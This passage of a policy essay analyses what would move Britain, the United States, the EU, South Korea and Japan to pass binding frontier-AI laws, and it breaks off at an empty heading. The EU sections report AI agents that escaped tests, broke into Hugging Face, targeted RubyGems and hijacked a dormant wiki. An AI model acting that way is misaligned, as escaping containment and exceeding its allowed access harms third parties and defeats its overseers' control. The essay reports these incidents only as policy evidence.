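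Burnham responded with four principles. People should be able to control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong, and developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work, perhaps from inside the companies. The fourth is that AI should be a force for good, with powerful models kept away from bad actors. Burnham said some people in the AI companies had told him that intervention was needed.

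These principles overlap with the committee's recommendations, but Burnham wanted to pursue them by agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents them as the basis of a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to negotiate during its G20 presidency in 2027. In the meantime, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The same announcement included a promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, such as water companies, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The principle that AI developers should report incidents quickly remained a request.

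Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent testing of advanced models on 6 December (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). He told the BBC that it would be "counterproductive" to legislate and lose access to frontier models as a result (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also said that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*), and pointed to the existing system, in which each regulator handles AI in its own industry (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). Burnham had called for independent checks six days earlier, so the two ministers' positions are consistent only if the checks are voluntary.

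| Position | Trigger stated or implied | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative government, February 2024 | All five conditions | Most arguably met; the fifth in dispute |
| Labour manifesto, 2024 | Winning the election | Met, but no law followed |
| Refusal of a kill switch, September 2026 | Other countries restrict the same models | Not met |
| Narayan, October 2026 | "Wherever necessary"; his examples suggest visible harm in Britain | Too vague to test |
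| Burnham, November 2026 | An international agreement | Talks planned for 2027 |
| Reynolds, December 2026 | Confidence that Britain would keep its access to foreign models | No agreed test |

### How the five conditions stand

Labour ministers don't have to follow a Conservative checklist, but it is still useful for identifying what they and their critics disagree about.

Burnham's statements largely meet the first condition. The prime minister has warned of "a dangerous tipping point" and called for new guardrails, so he can't easily maintain that existing mitigations are adequate. The evidence behind the warning is less settled, since AISI was describing what could happen and stressed its uncertainty.

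Whether the government has identified a targeted intervention depends on what it wants to require. Kyle's testing duty was one candidate. Incident reporting is another, and British drafters could work from the text of California's SB 53. A standard for how safe a model must be would be much harder to write. In 2024 the UK government doubted that available techniques were good enough for AISI to declare any system safe, so a licence based on such a declaration looks premature.

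The third condition, a lack of confidence in voluntary measures, is the easiest to meet. Important developers such as DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, and some signatories have published no safety framework. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind, which cooperates with AISI, was failing to keep its commitments because of a new way of releasing models. Even if Google DeepMind has kept its commitments, the voluntary system still leaves out important developers.

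The fourth condition concerns existing legal powers, which cover the use of AI better than its development. A financial regulator can act against a bank that uses a model badly, but it has little say over how an AI company trains the model or uses it internally. Burnham's main worry was that AI might soon improve itself inside these companies with little human involvement. Sector-based oversight does not address that risk, especially when the companies are abroad.

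The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could give the United Kingdom binding powers over AI developers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, describes a government clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalize those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a milder account of what is probably the same amendment, describing its aim as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

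Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the bill was close to completion when the House of Commons considered amendments from the Lords on 24 November. If the clause is as broad as Smith thinks, it would give ministers something like a reserve power, which Parliament enacts now for use later. But ministers could use it at their discretion, whereas a true reserve power has a stated condition for its use. A clause that broad would also weaken the case for a separate testing statute, at least for models that essential services use.

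Most of the remaining disagreement is about the fifth condition, whether a law would reduce the risk significantly without doing too much damage. In terms of the earlier threshold rule, Reynolds is arguing that the cost of a law (*C*) is high and that the share of the loss it would prevent (*r*) is low. More alarming test results are therefore unlikely to persuade him, because they mainly raise the estimated chance of harm.

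### Which reasons for delay evidence could change

Of Britain's reasons for not legislating, the fear of losing access to foreign models is the most open to evidence. Britain has a lot at stake, as AI could add up to £38 billion a year to national output, according to estimates cited by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. There is some evidence on how regulation affects access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

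Britain has no frontier AI law and the EU has one, so the difference of four percentage points gives a crude idea of what a similar law might add. If the benefits of AI fell in proportion, the cost would be 4% of £38 billion, or about £1.5 billion a year. This could easily be too high, because delayed models still become available and other EU rules may have caused some of the delays. It could also be too low, because the EU is a much larger market, which gives companies more reason to put up with its rules, and because the Commission has only recently been able to enforce them.

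Even allowing for that, the figures mostly suggest friction, while Reynolds's argument depends on companies coming closer to withdrawing. Release dates in the EU over the next year or two will be much better evidence, because they will show how companies behave under enforcement. Ministers could also ask each developer which duties would cause it to withhold a model from Britain, and publish the answers. A disclosure law like California's would probably do little to reduce Britain's access to models, since the largest developers already have to comply with one at home. Compulsory testing is riskier, because a slow test could delay a model's release in Britain alone.

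A better argument for caution, which ministers have emphasised less, is that companies may share unreleased models with AISI partly because it can't punish them. If testing became a legal duty, they might hand over only what the statute required, and the government could know less than it does now. AISI could help to settle this by publishing how often developers refuse, limit or delay its access. If they rarely do, the government would have a strong reason to keep the arrangement voluntary, but much of the argument for that would disappear if they often do.

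Parliament can regulate what foreign companies sell in Britain, as ministers sometimes point out, so the claim that British law can't reach foreign developers is only partly right. In his October speech, Narayan boasted of standing up to "the richest man in the world" and having the British position "upheld in practice". In August the government proposed letting ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a risky technology supplier, or to disable equipment they had already installed. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, saying that these powers would let the government "act before a threat materialises", which is the same argument that supporters of a frontier AI law make.

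Parliament can't stop a company in California or China from building a dangerous model, or recall model weights that people have already downloaded. If the main danger is that a developer abroad loses control of its own system, a British law on its own would prevent very little of the harm, and Reynolds is right that no single country can legislate the problem away, though the United States comes closest to being an exception. But a British law could do much more about failures in the models that British hospitals, banks and power companies use. Evidence about which danger is greater would therefore change how much weight to give the argument that British law doesn't reach far enough.

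The arguments about access and reach are also in tension. A law that matters enough to developers to drive them out of the British market could presumably influence what they do to stay in it. Both objections can hold for a badly designed law that annoys companies without making their models safer, but that is mainly a reason to design a better law.

Britain's wish to stay in step with Washington reflects a judgment about trade, investment and diplomacy, so no finding about AI would directly change it. That judgment may be sensible, but it means Britain will legislate when American politics allows it, whatever AISI discovers. It also leaves open which American policy Britain should follow, since several states have passed binding laws and the federal government has not.

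Burnham's plan for an international compact has a similar weakness. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to take part. If Britain waits for an agreement before legislating, either country can block British legislation by refusing to sign. Ministers could reduce this problem by saying now which measures they would adopt at home if the talks failed. Incident reporting would be a natural first choice because Burnham already supports it in principle and it would be useful even if no other country adopted it.

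## What would move the United States to legislate

The US government has never published conditions for legislating like the five that British ministers set out in 2024. Readers have to infer its conditions from the bills that governors signed or vetoed and the ones that Congress and the president stopped. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three states passed binding laws on frontier AI. The federal government had the same evidence but mostly responded with voluntary agreements.

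### Why California vetoed one bill and passed another

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of frontier AI rules, concludes that the bill went much further than the EU's AI Act. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and at least $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely and companies that run large computing clusters to check who their customers were. It would also have put duties on auditors.

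In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which roughly means evidence of how their abilities and dangers were developing. He also thought its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not say what evidence would be enough.

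The *California Report*, which Newsom then commissioned, took a broader view of what counts as evidence, but it did not name a level of danger at which California should legislate either. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, three months after the report's final version came out.

SB 53 probably covers fewer smaller models than SB 1047 would have, which suggests that the danger from smaller models was not the real obstacle. The law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to alert the legislature if less wealthy developers posed a catastrophic risk, but lawmakers dropped that requirement.

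The burden on developers changed much more. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no duties for computing companies, and mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own plans. Under the threshold rule set out earlier, a less burdensome law needs less evidence of danger. Newsom could therefore have been right both to veto SB 1047 and to sign SB 53, even if his estimate of the danger never changed.

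Lobbying also explains some of the difference. The *California Report* favoured having independent experts evaluate models. Legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The report's other proposal, protection for whistleblowers, stayed in the bill. CSIS sees the removal, and a similar retreat in New York, as a sign that such requirements are fragile when industry opposes them.

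### What the three state laws require

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess the risk of catastrophe and take steps to reduce it. A catastrophe means, roughly, harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The table shows where the laws differ, with SB 1047 for comparison.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
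| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has duties | Developers, computing companies, auditors | Developers | Developers | Developers, auditors |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Same as California | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
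| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No | No | No |

The fines in state AI laws are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's legislature first voted for fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but the final RAISE Act cut these to $1 million and $3 million. SB 1047 would have set its largest fines at up to 10% of a model's training cost for a first violation that caused harm, or $10 million for the cheapest model it covered.

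Even if regulators caught every violation, a maximum fine of $1 million would deter only shortcuts worth less than that. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. A developer might still obey because a breach would embarrass it or help someone sue, but breaking a voluntary commitment already carries some of that risk. The added effect of these laws therefore comes mainly from the public disclosures they require and from the Illinois audit.

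Each law also made the next one easier to pass. A developer that has written a framework for California can reuse most of it in New York, so the second law adds little work and probably achieves less too. CSIS observes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This suggests that states legislate once the leading companies already do most of what a bill requires.

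Illinois only partly fits this pattern, because it kept the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Its governor signed the bill in July 2026, three months after Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos because of its hacking ability. New evidence may have made a stricter law possible, although local politics could also explain the difference.

Federal opposition did not stop states from passing AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws were "onerous". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month.

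### How the White House responded to Mythos

Trump's second administration began by removing AI rules and trying to stop states from adding their own. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. The White House's March 2026 legislative plan would still have overridden state laws and created no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

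The administration began to reconsider this position after Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which models with major security implications could be released only "after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have been close to a licensing requirement, though the administration had spent more than a year attacking much lighter rules.

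The idea was soon scaled back. Trump postponed signing an order in May because he was concerned that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks before release, but only if the developer agrees. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts. It also encourages them to give early access to some operators of critical infrastructure, who would need time to repair weaknesses that a new model could exploit.

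Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration issued a binding export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model. Officials therefore thought the evidence was strong enough to legally restrict foreigners' access, but not to make an American company submit its models for testing. They needed no new statute because export controls already existed. Evidence about hacking can apparently trigger binding federal action when officials see a foreign threat.

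The June order could have produced evidence for Congress, but the administration kept the resulting testing framework secret. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. Legislators can't judge whether voluntary testing works if they don't know what companies agreed to, though some secrecy about test results is reasonable because they may reveal how to carry out an attack.

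### The bills that stalled in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House. Another House draft included a three-year bar on state laws.

The Senate's main negotiation was between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have required AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care"), let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed party leaders to hold a vote on a separate bill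 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the Commerce Committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said they did not yet have a bipartisan agreement on the bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The talks stalled even though conditions for a law looked unusually good. AI agents had broken into outside systems over the summer, the heads of AI companies were asking for regulation, and members of both parties were willing to write it. OpenAI was the company most supportive of the committee's talks, according to Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

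Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that opponents in the Senate blocked another bill that day, which would have required access to new models 45 days before release. The June order already asked companies for 30 days, so the bill would have added only about two weeks for a company that was cooperating. More importantly, it would have removed companies' option to refuse.

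House Speaker Mike Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation. He said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles that a House task force had set out earlier, and that consensus was "elusive". Rapid progress is a better argument for a law that a regulator can update than for waiting. If it were a reason to wait, evidence that AI is becoming more powerful would always count against legislating, however dangerous the new abilities are.

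### The accord of 29 September

Also on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety agreement with Trump at the White House. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These are almost certainly the same document, since both reports give the same date, signatories and four commitments.

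The companies agreed to four layers of checks. First, internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

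The third layer is a real change, because the industry had helped to defeat compulsory outside evaluation in New York only about a year earlier. Either the summer's incidents had persuaded companies that audits were worthwhile, or their objection had always been to compulsion. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism, so it is consistent with either explanation.

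The accord also contains the nearest thing to a federal trigger for legislation. It says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, Mascellino reports, but sets no condition or date for doing so. The people involved disagreed about what the accord meant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta each called it a start. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

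Trump also gave a reason for relying on the companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes him saying that the models are so complex that it is hard for an outsider to examine them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI or the CIA to catch anyone who used a model for harm. His point about complexity has some force, because a regulator that doesn't understand a model can't make it safer. But the accord depends on outside auditors, so it won't work either if outsiders can't examine the models. Policing misuse afterwards also does nothing about harm that nobody intended.

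### The argument over a federal law

The libertarian Cato Institute supports the administration on self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The best argument for self-regulation is that voluntary rules are flexible. That argument would be stronger if the accord specified when the audits would begin or who outside the company would see them.

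Other groups that worry about heavy regulation still accept some law. AEI, a conservative think tank, thinks the law should start by mandating transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. These groups therefore disagree partly about sequence, since Cato is willing to see what the companies build first and AEI wants a legal duty to disclose from the beginning.

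A coalition of 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for much more in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They wanted compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. As evidence, they cited the summer's incidents, the accounts of several whistleblowers and the companies' lack of openness about incidents involving unreleased models.

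This evidence supports the coalition's demand for audits better than its demand for standards. If companies hide what happens inside them, independent inspection is the obvious remedy. Setting a government standard also requires knowing what safe practice is, which a record of failures does not show. The coalition could reasonably reply that auditors need something to measure companies against, and that the companies' own promises are a weak standard.

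The coalition also demanded that federal law set a floor and not preempt stricter state rules. Suppose state laws already prevent 5% of the expected loss from frontier AI. A federal law that would prevent 15% by itself but overrides the state laws adds only 10 percentage points, and one that would prevent 4% leaves the public less protected than before. Preemption saves companies from having to comply with several laws, but the three state laws have so much in common that the saving for frontier developers is probably modest.

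At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley proposed a different kind of law, saying he would introduce legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). With a liability law, Congress would not have to decide in advance which precautions are best. It is unsettled whether courts can already hold companies liable for such attacks. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking an existing computer fraud law in one of the summer's incidents, while Anthropic has told prospective investors that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from its chatbots. A ruling that existing law covers such attacks would weaken the case for Hawley's bill.

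### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic has asked for federal legislation more insistently than most developers, so the bill it drafted in private attracted close attention when Politico published the text on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The danger would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court that these conditions were met.

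Independent evaluators would check developers' models and have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of any imminent risk. They would register with the department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

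Safety advocates reacted angrily. Shakeel Hashim argued in the newsletter Transformer that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it set no standards for evaluators and made it much harder to block a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic conceded that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

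Some of the draft is defensible. Blocking a product is a severe step, and a court hearing protects companies from officials who act on a whim or a grudge. But requiring imminent danger sets a very high standard of proof. A model with a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected cost of $5 billion, which could easily justify a delay, yet a judge might well find that the damage was not imminent. Bullock's objection is also strong, because an auditor that depends on developers for work has a reason to please them even if no single fee depends on the result.

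A month later Amodei made a more ambitious proposal in public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests that federal legislation should rest on five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of an employee.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.
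5. Government and industry would control the pace at which the most advanced AI develops.

The first two already have counterparts in state law, and Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. The last two go well beyond what California, New York or Illinois requires. They also need the most evidence, since slowing AI development would delay its benefits for everyone.

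AEI's point about prescriptive rules applies especially to a speed limit. Legislators would have to define how much AI involvement in AI research is too much, and developers could reorganise their work to stay under the threshold. Foreign competition is also a problem. Amodei himself insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he has called for coordination with China while keeping export controls, so an American speed limit would depend partly on what China does. Sceptics can also argue that a leading company has less to lose from a slower race than the rivals trying to catch up.

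Amodei responds to the general suspicion of self-interest by citing occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead. Those are relevant, but the revised bill Anthropic has promised will be a better test, because it will show whether the company wants Congress to enact all the principles in his essay or only the easier ones.

### What changed minds

Evidence influenced the White House. Mythos led an administration hostile to regulation to ask for early access to models, and the summer's incidents came shortly before a more detailed set of promises. But both measures were voluntary. On this record, another alarming test or incident would probably lead to another voluntary agreement, unless officials saw it as a foreign threat that existing powers could address.

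Company lobbying seems to have affected the content of laws more than their timing. Industry opposition helped remove compulsory evaluation from bills in California and New York, but when executives asked for regulation in September 2026, they did not get it. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes their warnings as "slamming into political intransigence". Their requests may also have been less significant than headlines suggested, because companies risk little by asking for regulation when the president opposes it, and companies that agree on the need for a law can still disagree about its provisions.

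Trump's opposition remains the most obvious obstacle after the November elections. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will decide which bills receive hearings and votes from January 2027, but Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A federal law before 2029 therefore needs either his consent or many Republican votes. Preemption is the concession most likely to win his consent, since he has sought it from the beginning, but it is also the one the September coalition most wanted Democrats to refuse.

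The elections could produce new evidence sooner than new law. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and subpoena documents without the president's signature. They could ask the six companies whether they have appointed the outside auditors they promised, demand the auditors' findings, and request the secret testing framework. If the companies have kept their promises and the auditors have found few problems, Republicans who prefer self-regulation will have a much better argument than they had in September. The accord will be harder to defend as an alternative to law if the audits have not happened.

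## Why the EU and South Korea legislated while Canada, Australia and Japan held back

In November 2023 the EU, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Japan all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". By December 2026 the EU and South Korea had binding rules for such models, but the other three did not. All five had publicly agreed about the danger, so disagreement about it probably doesn't explain their different decisions.

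### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had used a large language model. Its draft regulated AI by use, with strict duties for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's motive was partly commercial, because it wanted to prevent the 27 member states from writing different laws. The Council of the EU describes the Act's purpose as promoting innovation while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

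General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act, according to CSIS. The European Parliament voted for rules on the underlying models in June 2023. That autumn France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December 2023, with the heaviest for models that pose "systemic risk".

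At that point nobody had shown that a general-purpose model had caused serious, large-scale harm, and the Act did not require such proof. Its definition of systemic risk covers effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a developer that disagrees has to argue that its model does not. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the developer, as the EU had already done for chemical producers under its REACH regulation. But the rule is much weaker than the strong precautionary principle, because a developer can still release a model without proving that it is safe.

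Computing power is a crude substitute for evidence of danger. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models, some of which are probably harmless. But it lets the Commission identify most of the models it needs to watch without waiting for a reliable test of dangerous capabilities.

### A voluntary code under a binding duty

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the chance of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers, including chemical and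 biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The Code of Practice turns these general duties into specific measures. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. Companies that sign and follow the Code get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and must supply more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta did not, but it must still meet every duty in the Act.

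The Code makes the law less rigid because the Commission can have the measures revised without reopening the statute. A drawback is that companies helped shape the measures the Commission now uses to judge them.

For the first year, the European Commission could not penalize anyone. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, relied on informal talks with developers about how they were complying. The Commission still calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves compulsion for when they are not enough.

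### What the Commission can now demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and request access to its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company offers commitments during an investigation, the Commission can make them legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

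Fines of that size could deter much larger shortcuts than California's could, but only if the AI Office can detect the shortcuts. Shortly before the new powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission used its powers within a month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in late August that it had asked some leading developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had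 received requests, many of them about copyright. Some developers had never published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about it, so a year of binding duties without penalties had not made them comply.

The EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn offer a more direct comparison between voluntary and compulsory disclosure. Over the summer, both companies had revealed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a report that both companies had voluntarily given the office documents, and that it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what the office asked for: every instance in which a model had breached containment,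 whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. A government that relied on cooperation could only have accepted the first set of documents or asked again.

It isn't yet clear how much more the Commission learned by insisting, because it was still assessing the replies in December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people who told Bloomberg that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

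### The gap for unreleased models

An exemption in the Act may limit the planned investigations. According to MLex (2026), the law does not cover research, testing and development of models that are not on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but it is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, was a research model it never released. The Commission might respond, according to Stanciuc, that OpenAI failed to assess risks properly during its internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies at that stage.

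The duty to report incidents has similar problems. Developers must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without measurable harm. In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website and posted about 18,000 messages there. The Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived.

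OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face breach, but it filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that its agents reportedly targeted in May (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The company said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Outside researchers uncovered both the RubyGems incident and the hijacked website. That is a serious weakness in a system that relies on developers to notice and report their own failures. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

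This is a drawback of legislating before much evidence existed. British ministers warned in 2024 that early rules would miss the real risks. The EU did write its rules mainly for products on sale, whereas models in testing caused some of the most worrying incidents of 2026. But early legislation gave the Commission the power to ask about those incidents, and legislators can amend a statute. The EU proposed and passed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, in less than nine months. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 at the earliest and banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Lawmakers could narrow the research exemption in the same way, although Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*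 (2026)).

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024. The government wanted to give companies legal certainty, strengthen the country's position in AI and protect people's rights. Much of the Act promotes the industry, for example by supporting data centres and training data.

When South Korea passed its AI Basic Act, the most visible harm from AI there was a wave of fake sexual images of women and girls. The National Assembly had already passed a separate law against possessing or viewing such images. They were good evidence for the Act's requirement to label AI-generated content, but they were not evidence about catastrophic risk from frontier models. South Korea does not seem to have had better evidence about that risk than anyone else.

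The Act's frontier provision is correspondingly light. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks and set up a system to monitor safety incidents. When the law took effect in January 2026, officials acknowledged that no existing model met all the criteria for this duty. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines should come no earlier than January 2027.

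Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Officials wanted to use existing laws and voluntary guidance wherever possible, and they worried that Japan was falling behind in AI investment and use. They also recognised that many Japanese people were uneasy about AI. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the Act contains no penalties. It is therefore not binding law in the sense used here, and Japan still relied on guidance for frontier models in December 2026.

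South Korea and Japan differ less in practice than their labels suggest. Both passed laws mainly to promote AI, and neither can impose a fine large enough to matter to OpenAI or Google. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted a mandatory system for reporting incidents involving general-purpose AI by July 2025. South Korea's advantage is a legal structure it can build on. For example, its government sets the computing threshold for the safety duty by decree, so it could extend that duty to more models without a new statute.

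### Canada and Australia

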